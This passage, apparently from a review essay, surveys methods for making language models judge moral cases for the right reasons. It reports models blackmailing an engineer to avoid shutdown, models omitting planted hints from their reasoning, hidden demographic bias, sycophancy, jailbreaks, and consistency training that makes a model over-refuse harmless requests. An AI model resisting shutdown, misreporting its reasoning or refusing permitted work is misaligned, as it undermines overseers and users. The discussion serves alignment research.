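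The simple model compensated for the low weights with larger representations. A word's contribution to the average is its weight multiplied by its representation, so making the weight forty times smaller has no effect if the representation becomes forty times larger. Pruthi and colleagues observed such growth on a related task, identifying a person's gender. They also tested a recurrent network, which passes information from word to word before it computes attention, so the neighbouring words already carry the gender by then. When the researchers set the attention on the pronouns to zero after training, this network's accuracy stayed above 99 percent, while the simple model's fell to about 50 percent.

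The penalized attention weights also misled people. Three graduate students looked at predictions from recurrent networks, with words highlighted by attention weight. They thought gender had influenced 66 percent of the ordinary model's predictions and none of the penalized model's.

The penalty did change what the simplest model could do on another task, classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Pruthi and colleagues added a random Wikipedia sentence to each review and applied the penalty to the review's own words, so a model that did not use those words could only guess. The table gives percentages.

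| Model | Accuracy without the review | Accuracy without the penalty | Accuracy with the penalty | Attention on the review, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 48.9 | 70.7 | 48.4 | 48.4 → 8.7 |
| Recurrent network | 49.1 | 76.9 | 61.0 | 77.7 → 0.07 |
| BERT | 50.4 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 59.0 → below 0.001 |

The simple model lost all its accuracy, the recurrent network lost more than half of its advantage over guessing, and BERT lost almost nothing. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that the two smaller models lacked the capacity to lower their attention while keeping their accuracy. If so, attention penalties become less reliable as models grow, and current language models are much larger than BERT.

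Attention weights can carry information about what a model relies on. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) took the attention weights of ordinary recurrent networks and built them into a much simpler classifier that looks at each word separately. On film reviews, this classifier got an F1 score of 0.905, compared with 0.863 when it gave all words equal weight. They then trained other networks to make similar predictions with attention weights as different as possible from the original ones. With those weights, the simple classifier scored only 0.700. The altered weights worked just as well on one of the four datasets, about anaemia, but the ordinary weights were clearly better on the other three. Attention can therefore be informative in a model that has not been trained to change it, but a penalty on attention trains the model to do exactly that.

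### Better attribution without better generalization

Attribution can also be a poor guide when training does not target it directly. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, trained networks to detect enlarged hearts on chest X-rays from two imaging centres. In the training data, 90 percent of the sick patients came from one centre and 90 percent of the healthy ones from the other. The test data reversed this, so a network that learned to recognize the centre would do badly. The researchers used masks to mark the image edges as irrelevant.

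They measured performance by the probability that a network ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, which is 0.5 for guessing. An ordinary network scored 0.70, below the 0.93 it reached when the centre didn't predict the disease. With the penalty of Ross and colleagues, it scored 0.57. A similar penalty on the gradient of the difference between the two outputs, which does not vanish when the model is undecided, raised the score to 0.74. The best result, 0.77, came from scrambling the pixels outside the relevant region during training. But this network's attributions overlapped with the relevant region slightly less than the ordinary network's did (0.38 against 0.40, where 1 is perfect).

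The mismatch was larger for pneumonia, where the angle of the X-ray predicted the disease in training. One method raised the score from 0.20 to 0.68 while the overlap fell from 0.10 to 0.08. Another gave the best overlap, 0.17, but scored 0.49, no better than guessing. On an artificial task with a misleading mark in a known corner, attribution and performance improved together, much as one would expect from the digit experiment.

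Viviano and colleagues point out that their masks cannot remove a misleading signal inside the relevant region. For example, an imaging centre's equipment might affect how the lungs look as well as the edges of the picture. Moral cases can have a similar problem, because the sentence that describes a broken promise may also reveal the speaker's dialect. The researchers caution that they used small samples, large shifts and only medical images, so the mismatch may be smaller elsewhere.

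### Words, concepts and verdicts

A developer who does not want ethnicity to matter could mean three things: the model should not rely on the word that states it, should not represent ethnicity internally, or should not change its verdict when only the ethnicity changes. A model can meet one of these demands without meeting the others. For example, if it ignores the word, it can often still infer ethnicity from the rest of the text. A model that represents ethnicity also need not discriminate, and may need the representation to recognize a racist insult.

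*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction with a model that screens résumés, which may represent an applicant's gender as long as its decision does not depend on it. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), on image classifiers, draws a similar contrast between two kinds of test. Researchers check whether a concept is gone by trying to recover it from the model's internal states, usually with a limited type of detector. They check what a state does by replacing it with the state from another input and observing the effect on the output. The two tests can disagree, because a detector may find a concept that does not affect the output or miss one that does.

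Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, changes the model's internal representations during training. Language models often represent a concept as a direction in their activations, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer. If *v* is a direction of length 1, the developer replaces each activation *z* with *z* − (*z*·*v*)*v* during training, which removes the part of *z* along *v*. The developer can remove several directions at once. The updates to the model are also computed with these directions removed, so training cannot lower the loss by using the concept along those directions.

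*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared concept ablation with several other methods in nine set-ups. In each, the training data showed a wanted trait and an unwanted one. For example, a model trained on reckless extreme-sports advice in French was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned in general. On average, concept ablation was worse at suppressing the unwanted trait while keeping the wanted one than the paper's own method, which attaches a removable component that already has the unwanted trait, so that training is less likely to instil that trait in the rest of the model. The confidence intervals were wide, and the ranking varied between set-ups. The unwanted traits were behaviours, such as flattery or hate speech, so the comparison only indirectly concerns features of a case, such as ethnicity.

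In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) edited language models' representations of race and gender while the models were running, rather than during training. They asked the models which applicants to interview and told them not to discriminate. This instruction worked in simple tests, but the bias returned when they added realistic details about the company. With Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, the gap in interview rates between Black and White applicants grew from 2 to 11 percentage points, in favour of Black applicants. Race and gender never appeared in the models' written reasoning.

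To find the direction for race, Karvonen and Marks took the difference between the average activations for the two groups in a set of artificial scenarios. They then moved every activation to the midpoint between the groups along that direction. This usually brought the gap below 1 point and always below 2.5. It lowered scores on a general knowledge test by between 0.1 and 3.7 points, depending on the model. The edit only covers features the developer thinks of, and Karvonen and Marks considered only Black and White applicants and men and women. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) reports that language models favour female and Black candidates but penalise disabled ones. An edit for race and gender would not be designed to correct the penalty for disability.

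Bias in a model's representations also may not show up in behavioural tests. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that changing only a person's demographic details can change how strongly a model's activations match its representation of expertise, even where behavioural tests detect no difference. If the requirement covers only verdicts, such a model meets it. But Karvonen and Marks's models had also passed the simple tests, so a developer would be right to look for cases where the difference affects the verdict.

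Fel and colleagues directly penalize a model's reliance on an unwanted concept. They measure how sensitive the model's output is to changes in its activation along the direction for that concept, and add the square of this sensitivity to the loss. The model can still represent the concept as long as its output does not depend on it. They tested the penalty on bird images whose backgrounds perfectly predicted the label in training. Even for the worst-affected combination of bird and background, accuracy reached the maximum they considered achievable. In language models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, the penalty also reduced the tendency to flatter the user, with no change to the training examples.

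This is a better target than attention or the mere presence of a concept, but it still depends on finding the right direction. Fel and colleagues describe how training against an internal measurement can move a concept to another direction, or encode it in a more complicated way that a linear detector misses. In most of their settings, a newly fitted linear detector could still find the concept. A developer should therefore refit the detector after training and check the model's verdicts on pairs of cases that differ only in the unwanted feature.

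### Proxies that may matter themselves

Even with the asker's ethnicity removed from a case, the postcode may reveal it. If the labels favour one ethnic group, a model can still lower its loss by inferring who belongs to that group, and penalising it for using the group's name makes it more likely to rely on the postcode.

Language models are good at this kind of inference. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) used 100 résumés written for jobs in Singapore to make 4,000 versions that differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. From these details alone, the models tested identified ethnicity with macro F1 scores of 0.925 to 0.997 and gender with scores of 0.911 to 0.980. For one model, removing the languages lowered its ethnicity score from 0.972 to 0.130. Across 18 models, hiring decisions tended to favour résumés with details associated with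 Chinese and Caucasian men, although the qualifications were identical.

The developer shouldn't simply forbid the languages too, because for some jobs, such as interpreting, a language is a qualification. Tan and colleagues could treat languages as irrelevant only because they had left out every job that required one. Colleges raise a similar problem. Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured applicants who mentioned a historically Black college, and that their edit for race, built from other data, reduced this bias. That suggests the models were partly using the college to infer race, but as the researchers acknowledge, a college can also signal other things, such as its academic focus.

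In moral cases, a proxy for group membership can also be a valid excuse. Suppose a classifier judges people who broke a promise to repay a loan, and that serious hardship excuses them. In group A, 60 percent of these people are in hardship, compared with 20 percent in group B. A classifier that uses only hardship will correctly excuse three times as large a share of group A as of group B.

Now the developer tries to remove ethnicity by deleting the direction along which the two groups' average activations differ. Let *r* be 1 for group A and 0 for group B, let *h* be 1 for people in hardship and 0 for others, and suppose that the model stores *r* and *h* along two perpendicular directions. The averages differ by 1 in *r* and by 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 in *h*, so the deleted direction contains some of each. Apart from a constant factor, the model is left with *h* − 0.4*r*. Its average is 0.2 in both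 groups, as the developer intended, but a person in hardship now scores 1 in group B and only 0.6 in group A. The edit equalises the averages by making the model register less hardship in members of group A than in members of group B whose circumstances are the same.

The developer can avoid this by computing the direction from cases that differ only in ethnicity, as the artificial scenarios in Karvonen and Marks's study were meant to. Hardship then has the same average in both groups, so it stays out of the deleted direction. But to build such cases, the developer must decide to hold hardship fixed. A developer who saw hardship as only a proxy for ethnicity, like a postcode, would let it vary too, and neither the activations nor the penalty would reveal the mistake.

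## Does teaching a model the reasons for verdicts change how it judges new cases?

Unlike a penalty on ethnicity, a written explanation can record why hardship excuses a missed repayment. Without that information, the penalty can end up weakening the excuse. Suppose a training example adds that the borrower did nothing wrong because she had lost her job and had no money left. This explanation gives her hardship as the reason for the verdict and leaves out her ethnicity. Researchers call such text a rationale when they use it as training data.

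How much a rationale narrows the range of functions a model might learn depends on how the model uses it. A model could learn to write the correct rationale after each verdict without changing its verdicts on new cases.

### Generalizing from one explained example

Machine-learning researchers worked on explanations long before language models could write them. Mitchell argued in 1980 that no learner can generalize beyond its examples without a bias. *Explanation-Based Generalization* (Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli, 1986) described a method that uses prior knowledge of the subject to generalize from a single example.

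One of their problems is to learn when it is safe to stack one object on another. The learner starts with a definition, that stacking is safe if the lower object is not fragile or the upper one is lighter. It also has a domain theory, a set of rules and facts about the subject, such as that weight is volume times density and that an end table normally weighs 5 units. Then it receives one example, a red box with a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1 on top of a blue end table. The method has two steps:

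1. Explain: the learner proves from the domain theory that the example fits the definition. The box weighs 0.1 and the table 5, so the box is lighter and the stacking is safe.
2. Generalize: the learner works back through the proof to find conditions under which every step would still hold. The resulting rule is that any object whose volume times density is below 5 can safely go on an end table.

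The proof doesn't use the colours, so the rule doesn't include them. A learner that only looks for similarities between examples has no proof to exclude irrelevant features. Mitchell and colleagues remark that it might just as well consider whether the two objects' owners are of different sexes.

In the promise example, suppose Carla honestly promises to help Dan move house, then stays in bed, and the label is "wrong". This label alone halves the 4.3 billion possible functions. Suppose an explanation adds that her failure was wrong because she had promised, Dan had used no deceit, and helping would have caused no serious harm. If the explanation is a valid proof, it holds whatever Dan's ethnicity and however formal their wording, so it settles four cases instead of one and divides the number of functions by 16. It implies nothing about cases with deceit or serious harm. Mitchell and colleagues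 note the same limitation in their method, which usually yields a rule narrower than the full concept because the proof covers only one way of fitting the definition.

But a learner that can prove that Carla's failure was wrong must already have rules about when promises bind and what excuses breaking them. With those rules, it could have worked out the verdict without the example. Mitchell and colleagues accept this, and treat learning as turning knowledge the learner already has into a form it can apply quickly. Nobody has such a domain theory for ethics, and if McDowell is right, nobody can write a complete one.

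They also discuss a program with a much weaker theory, closer to what rationales give a language model. ANALOGY, built by Patrick Winston and others, had a library of objects with notes about causes, but no general rules. The notes recorded, for example, that a brick's flat bottom made it stable and that a suitcase's handle made it easy to lift. The program used analogies with these objects to explain why a light object with a flat bottom, a handle and a hollow was a cup.

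Such an explanation is plausible, but a note about one brick does not prove what flat bottoms do in other objects. ANALOGY generalized anyway, as if every causal link in its notes held for all objects. A model trained on rationales has to generalize in a similar way from one borrower who lost her job to others who lost theirs. Holists about reasons would expect this to fail sometimes, for instance with a borrower who quit his job to avoid paying.

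### Explanations that choose between confounded features

Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, tested whether explanations can influence which feature an agent learns to use when several fit the training data. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, to train agents to move around a simulated room and pick the odd one out among several objects. During training, the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could earn every reward by using any one of these features. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture, so an agent's choice showed which feature it was using.

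Agents trained on rewards alone tended to choose by colour, the easiest feature to learn. Other agents also had to predict sentences explaining the task, and each agent's sentences mentioned only one feature, either colour, shape or texture. These agents chose by that feature more than 85 percent of the time, even when it was shape or texture. The sentences did not affect which choices earned a reward, and the agents did not need explanations during the test.

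The agents used the same memory to produce their sentences and their movements, so an agent that had to predict a sentence about texture had to store information about texture there. Lampinen and colleagues think this makes texture easier to use for the task. On related tasks, sentences drawn at random from other rooms gave no benefit, so the extra text alone does not explain the improvement. Showing the agents explanations without requiring them to predict any did not help either, perhaps because an agent can easily ignore an input.

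This is direct evidence that explanations can affect which function a model learns when several fit the data equally well. But the explanations worked for whichever feature the researchers picked, so the person writing them chose the function. An explanation of the promise labels that leaves out harm might mislead a model just as reliably.

The conditions were also favourable. A program generated the explanations, they were all correct, and the agents saw a great many similar ones. Lampinen and colleagues warn that some subjects may be too complex for simple explanations, so following them strictly could do harm. They also cite Hase and Bansal, who found that training language-processing models to produce explanations brought no improvement.

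### Demonstrations with and without reasons

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that models from several companies sometimes did seriously harmful things in fictional tests, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute Claude 4's behavior to a gap in its safety training, which was nearly all ordinary chat and didn't cover what the model should do when it acts on its own with access to email and other tools. They think that in those situations it fell back on what it had learned about AI characters from fiction. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

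Researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of example and measured how often it chose the harmful option in tests of blackmail, research sabotage, and framing someone for a crime. They first generated scenarios much like the tests and kept about 10,000 responses in which the model did not take the harmful option. Training on these responses lowered the rate of harmful choices only from 22 to 15 percent.

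They then generated new responses with extra instructions in the prompt, and deleted these before training. In the most effective version, they asked the model to think carefully about the role of AI, be open about its uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. The responses again avoided the harmful option, but discussed ethics and values more. Training on them lowered the rate to about 3 percent.

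In a third dataset, users ask for advice about difficult situations, often ones where they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network automated defences should be able to affect without human approval. The user faces the dilemma and Claude only advises, whereas in the tests the model has to act. Even so, 3 million tokens of this advice worked about as well as 85 million tokens of cases resembling the tests.

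| Examples used to fine-tune Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Harmful choices in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Cases like the tests, with the right choice | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of case, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of such cases | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice without the final rewriting step | not given | 19% |

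The advice data also gave the best overall result on an older version of Anthropic's broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. This result is more informative than the blackmail rate, because training on cases like the tests can lower the test score without improving behaviour much elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues give the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such cases and almost never blackmailed anyone. In situations far from its training, however, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such cases.

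### Did the reasons make the difference?

A strength of the comparison between 15 and 3 percent is that both datasets show the same choice, so the difference must come from the text around the labels. Kutasov and colleagues also repeated some of the measurements with 8,000 examples in every dataset and got similar results.

But along with reasons, the added instructions called for transparency and deference to humans, which could directly discourage blackmail and sabotage. The original examples also contained some reasoning, so the experiment compared some reasoning with more and different reasoning. In one example that Kutasov and colleagues quote, written without the added instructions, the model refuses to sabotage a rival system because doing so would compromise its integrity and create unpredictable risks.

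The advice data raise a similar problem. Claude wrote each answer with instructions to follow Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should think and behave. A new instance of Claude then rewrote the answer to match the relevant part of the constitution more closely. Without this rewrite, the rate of harmful choices rose to 19 percent, barely lower than with no training. Leaving out an earlier step, in which Claude improved the users' questions, raised the rate only to 2 percent.

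The first drafts almost certainly contained reasons too, since answers to requests for advice usually do. So the presence of reasons can't explain the gap between 19 and 1 percent. The rewriting may have improved the reasons, but it could also have changed the advice, the tone, or how well the answer fitted the question. Kutasov and colleagues describe this step as making the responses higher quality, which could include any of these changes.

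A cleaner experiment would keep the rewritten advice and remove the sentences that justify it. Another would swap the justifications between cases, much as Lampinen and colleagues gave their agents explanations from other rooms. If harmful choices stayed rare, something other than the reasons would be responsible. Kutasov and colleagues describe neither comparison, so their results show that the writing around a correct choice matters a great deal, but make it only plausible that the reasons are responsible.

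The advice dataset was also closer to the tests than its format suggests. To generate it, the researchers gave a model a summary of the behaviour that worried them, a model taking extreme action to advance its own interests, and asked which principles in the constitution were relevant. The examples therefore taught the principles that the tests would require, but in different situations. Generalizing to new situations is still useful, but here the researchers had to identify the failure first.

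Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their tests cover a few scenarios, so a rate of zero would not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. They worked mainly with two sizes of model, they do not fully understand why several of the methods work, and other companies might get different results. They also doubt that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training environments that reward cheating. The tests also show little about how a model would judge hard moral cases, because they measure whether it does the right thing in clear ones, such as when it could blackmail an engineer, which hardly anyone disputes is wrong.

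### Principles, policies and borrowed reasoning

Anthropic published Claude's current constitution in January 2026. It generally favors good values and judgment over strict rules, which can't cover every situation, and it explains the reasons for the rules it does contain. It acknowledges that rules are more predictable and make a model harder to manipulate, and it keeps a few absolute prohibitions, for example on helping to make weapons that could kill very large numbers of people.

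The constitution also argues that a model trained to follow a rule can generalize badly from it. A model taught always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this does not serve the person, might learn that it is the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. A rule without a reason is underspecified too, because several motives fit it, and the model may pick up a bad one. This is a hypothesis about inductive bias, and the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues are consistent with it but don't test it directly.

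They also tried to teach the constitution without demonstrations. They trained a model on invented documents about it, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and on stories in which an AI behaves well and the narrator describes its reasons. With enough of these documents and stories, blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent, though the stories were not about blackmail. The starting rate is higher than before because these models had received less safety training. The improvement lasted through further reinforcement learning, but the models had not fully adopted the constitution they knew. They answered differently depending on whether the researchers asked what Claude thinks or "what do you think".

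OpenAI's method, introduced in *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan et al., 2024), trains the private reasoning that a model writes before it answers, whereas the examples in *Teaching Claude Why* contain only what the user sees. To create training examples, a model receives a request together with the relevant safety policy, reasons about how the policy applies, and answers. Another model with access to the policy filters out poor examples. The researchers then remove the policy from the prompts and train on the remaining examples, so the model has to learn to recall the policy by itself. In a second stage, reinforcement learning rewards answers that comply with the policy.

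Both companies thus add guidance while generating examples and remove it before training, but the reasons they teach differ. Deliberative alignment mostly teaches a model to justify an answer by citing a policy, while the constitution is meant to explain why a policy would be a good one. When no policy covers a request, only the second kind of reason helps much, but a citation is easier to check. Guan and colleagues reported that their models resisted manipulation better and refused fewer harmless requests, and that the training carried over to other languages and encoded text. That transfer shows that a model can apply a policy to requests in unfamiliar forms, which is easier than applying it to moral problems the policy's writers never considered.

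Smaller models can also learn from reasons that a larger model writes. Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025), in *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, first compared ways of prompting twelve open models on four moral datasets. Asking for reasons before the verdict raised average accuracy in every model family. The best prompts asked the model to reason from first principles, or to combine care ethics with a psychological theory of basic values. A strong model using such prompts then wrote reasons and verdicts for a smaller model to imitate. The training loss is:

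−Σ<sub>t</sub> log *p*(*y*<sub>t</sub> | *x*, *y*<sub><t</sub>) + λ *L*<sub>consistency</sub>

Here *x* is the case and *y*<sub>t</sub> is token *t* of the larger model's reasons and verdict. The first term rewards the small model for predicting this text, and the second rewards it for giving reasons that agree in meaning with the larger model's. Chakraborty and colleagues report that the method transfers moral competence to small models.

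Neither term specifically rewards a verdict that follows from the reasons. If the larger model writes 200 tokens of reasons and a one-token verdict, the verdict is only one of the 201 terms in the sum, so a small model can do well mainly by learning to write similar reasons. Where the larger model relies on care ethics, the smaller one learns to argue from it too, whether or not it suits the case.

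### Poor generalization on moral benchmarks

The experiments in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* were less encouraging. The researchers trained BERT to identify which moral foundations a description involves. It came close to perfect accuracy on some of its training data but did clearly worse on new cases. More training data hardly helped, although it did help when BERT classified film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers argue that language models learn from how words occur together, while the moral point of a description often lies in what it leaves unsaid. For example, kicking a boy out of his own birthday party and not telling one's mother about smoking cannabis have almost no words in common, yet annotators placed both under the foundation that covers respect for authority and its violation.

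They also tested whether a simple kind of reason improves verdicts. Their datasets include a rule of thumb for each situation, for example that people who crash into someone's car should pay for the repairs. They trained Mistral either to write the verdict directly or to first write the rule of thumb, the moral foundation, or both. The table gives the word overlap between the model's verdicts and the annotators', from 0 to 1.

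| What the model writes before the verdict | Social Chemistry dataset | Moral Integrity Corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.230 | 0.071 |
| Rule of thumb | 0.464 | 0.061 |
| Moral foundation | 0.464 | 0.314 |
| Both | 0.463 | 0.306 |

The rule of thumb doubled the score on the first dataset and slightly lowered it on the second. The researchers suspect that the rules, which are much longer than the verdicts, made the task harder to learn. It may also matter that a rule of thumb, such as "You should pay for the repairs", often restates the verdict in general terms without explaining the reason for it.

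Even where the extra information helped, the models generalized mainly by similarity of meaning, though they relied less on training examples that closely resembled the new case.

Several of the same researchers proposed a remedy in *Pragmatic Inference for Moral Reasoning Acquisition* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They trained small Llama models to write out the steps between a situation and a verdict. The models had to say whether one should agree with a reply in a conversation, disagree or stay neutral. A reply such as "some people are built that way" can excuse someone or insult them, depending on the question. So the model first states what the reply implies, then connects this to one or more moral foundations, and then explains whether the reply upholds or violates them.

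Models were right in 64 to 68 percent of cases when they were given the correct foundations, and in 60 to 62 percent when they had to infer them. Models trained without the steps scored between 8 and 50 percent. The real improvement is probably smaller than this gap, because something basic must have gone wrong in most of the baseline runs. Nine of the twelve baseline scores were below a third, and always giving the most common of the three possible verdicts would be right at least that often.

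Liu and colleagues also tested the models on held-out cases from the same dataset, and used only cases on which all annotators had agreed, so the results do not show that the method generalizes to different kinds of moral problem. Accuracy was much lower for situations about sanctity, which were rare in the training data, than for those about care, which made up about 40 percent of it. If the models had learned a general way of reasoning from a foundation to a verdict, one would expect each foundation's frequency in the training data to matter less.

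One of their experiments does support the value of the written steps. They let a model reason, replaced the moral foundation it had written with the one annotators chose, and had it continue to a verdict. This raised accuracy in every set-up. The verdict therefore depended at least partly on the foundation the model had written, which can't be taken for granted.

### Do models judge by the reasons they state?

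There is clear evidence that some models' written reasoning leaves out things that influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) planted hints to the answer in questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 usually failed to mention the hint in their written reasoning. Like the hiring models that never mentioned race or gender, they gave other grounds for answers that had partly depended on the hint.

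In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar mismatch in moral dilemmas. They gave 13 models six dilemmas, including one about a broken promise, and had other language models classify the answers by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment (stage 1) to universal ethical principles (stage 6). Most human adults are around stage 4, which stresses rules and social order. The top two stages accounted for 86 percent of the models' answers, and the stage hardly varied between dilemmas.

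Kasat and colleagues infer that training has taught models the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning, which they call moral ventriloquism. But consistently scoring at a high stage is weak evidence for this. Someone who always appeals to rights may still judge a broken promise and a runaway trolley differently, because the cases involve different rights. And as Kasat and colleagues acknowledge, the highest stages resemble what developers train models to say, so the classification may simply reflect that training.

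Their comparison of reasons with choices is more relevant. Across all models, reasons and choices were fairly strongly associated (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1). But some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, tended to give high-stage reasons for choices that the researchers matched to lower stages. Two large models trained for reasoning showed the smallest gap. However, Kohlberg assigned stages to people's reasons, not their choices. In his best-known dilemma, a man must decide whether to steal a drug to save his wife, and people at the same stage defend either option. A choice therefore has no definite stage, so a mismatch does not show that the stated reason played no part in the choice.

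A better test would change the case and see whether the verdict changes as the reason implies. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system called CHIVE that does this for language models in general. It collects 30 responses to each prompt and looks for unexpected behaviour. A language model then proposes explanations and tests them with 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, measuring how often the behaviour still occurs after each edit. In one case, a model made a coding error, apparently because the parameter names were misleading. If so, renaming the parameters should remove the error.

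Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to test three tools that read a model's internal activations. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. None of the tools made its predictions more accurate than reading the transcript alone. The tools often detected both the feature and the behaviour, but almost never showed that one caused the other. So finding "harm" among a model's activations would not establish that harm explains its moral verdict.

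The researchers also trained two models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. Both became much better at judging whether removing a planted hint would change their answer, although their training had included no hints. So models can learn to report more accurately what influences them, and this carries over to a new kind of case. However, training them to write free-form explanations, the form moral rationales take, gave weaker and mixed results. Most of the behaviours were also simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in short stories, so the method remains unproven for moral judgment.

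### What a faithful explanation would have to predict

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually determined the model's verdict. Suppose a model concludes that Ana did nothing wrong by keeping her car keys, and explains that Ben was drunk and would have endangered people. If that is why it excused her, we should be able to predict its verdicts on edited versions of the case:

| Edit | Verdict on Ana that the explanation predicts |
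|---|---|
| Ben is sober | Wrong |
| Ben belongs to another ethnic group | Not wrong |
| Ben is sober but has just had a seizure | Not wrong |
| Ben is drunk, but his sober sister will drive | Wrong |

A model that reacts only to the word "drunk" would pass the first two tests but fail the last two, because those separate drunkenness from danger. Someone writing counterfactual pairs without an explanation in mind could easily miss this distinction.

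Correct predictions alone don't show that an explanation is faithful, though, because most people would judge all four cases the same way themselves and could guess the verdicts without reading it. The explanation should be credited only for how much it improves on predictions made from the original case and verdict alone, just as CHIVE credits a tool only for what it adds to the transcript. Faithfulness is therefore hardest to measure where models judge as people expect.

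A true explanation can also sometimes seem to fail. If Ben had turned up drunk and had also lied to get the promise, either fact would be enough to excuse Ana. A model that excused her because of the danger could still excuse her when Ben is sober, because of the lie. To test the explanation, the researcher has to remove the lie first, which requires knowing which other features could support the verdict.

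Training a model on reasons is also different from getting it to explain its verdicts faithfully. Lampinen and colleagues' agents generalized by the right feature without having to explain anything in the test. A model could also report its reasons accurately and still have bad ones. The classifier that ignores harm could condemn Ana because she made a promise and Ben used no deceit, and every edit would show that this was its reason.

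## Can invariance be built into the training objective?

Whatever reasons a model gives for excusing Ana, its verdict should stay the same when only Ben's ethnicity changes. Developers can train for this directly. Let *f* be the model, *T* a set of changes that should not matter, and *D* a measure of how far apart two outputs are. The loss is then:

label loss + λ · average of *D*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*t*(*x*))) over cases *x* and changes *t* in *T*

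The second term is a consistency loss, which compares two outputs of the same model and so, unlike a label-preserving edit, doesn't need a label. It could rule out every discriminatory function in the promise example. But it cannot correct a bad verdict, because a model that condemns everyone also has a consistency loss of zero.

Someone also has to write down *T*. A different design avoids this by using data collected in several places or periods and keeping only the features that predict the labels equally well in all of them. Researchers then don't have to name the irrelevant features, but they still have to choose the places and periods.

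### Training for equal answers

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, used a consistency loss against sycophancy and jailbreaks in language models. Sycophancy is agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a harmful request by wrapping it in other text, such as a role-play. In both cases the model often behaves well on the plain request, so its own answer to that request can serve as the training target for the wrapped one.

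The researchers compared two versions. Output training, which others had introduced, fine-tunes the model to answer the wrapped prompt with the same words it used for the plain one. Activation training penalizes the squared distance between the model's activations on the wrapped prompt and the original model's activations on the plain prompt, averaged over all layers and the matching tokens at the end of both prompts. The table gives percentages for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

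| Measure | Before | Activation training | Output training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resists a user's wrong suggestion | 86.0 | 86.7 | 89.2 |
| Accuracy on a general knowledge test, after sycophancy training | 90.3 | 87.8 | 89.1 |
| Jailbreaks that succeed (ClearHarm) | 67.8 | 52.2 | 2.9 |
| Jailbreaks that succeed (WildguardTest) | 47.2 | 24.0 | 8.4 |
| Harmless requests answered (XSTest) | 89.5 | 81.4 | 77.9 |
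| Harmless requests answered (WildJailbreak) | 98.1 | 95.2 | 73.1 |

Gemini had little sycophancy to remove. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 had more, and both methods raised its resistance from 68 to about 80 percent without lowering its accuracy. Output training worked far better than activation training against jailbreaks, but it also made Gemini refuse many more harmless requests. The share it answered fell from 98 to 73 percent, a drop too large to be chance even though the test sets have only 86 and 105 requests. The harmless requests in the test look harmful, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals than the table shows. Gemma 3's refusals of harmless requests rose less. Jailbreaks on ClearHarm fell from 76 to 11 percent, and it still answered 89 percent of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, down from 97 percent.

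The extra refusals probably occurred because the training data fit more than one rule. The researchers kept only examples where the model refused the plain request and answered the wrapped one, so every target in the jailbreak training was a refusal. Those examples are consistent with both "judge the request and ignore the wrapping" and "refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak". Irpan and colleagues expect that mixing in harmless examples, as developers commonly do, would solve the problem, but they left them out to compare the methods in isolation.

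They also warn that a model trained to ignore irrelevant information might ignore too much. This could easily happen with moral verdicts. Suppose a developer trains a model to judge Ana the same way whether or not the user adds "I think Ana was wrong". Another user might write, "I think Ana was wrong, because Ben had sobered up by then." The second half of that sentence is a relevant fact, but a model that has learned to ignore users' opinions could ignore it too.

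An advantage of the method is that the targets stay current. If a company changes its guidelines and retrains the model to follow them, the model's answers to plain requests change, and so do the targets for the wrapped ones. Outdated targets can make a model less accurate. When the researchers trained Gemini against sycophancy with answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, Gemini's accuracy on the general knowledge test fell from 90 to 66 percent.

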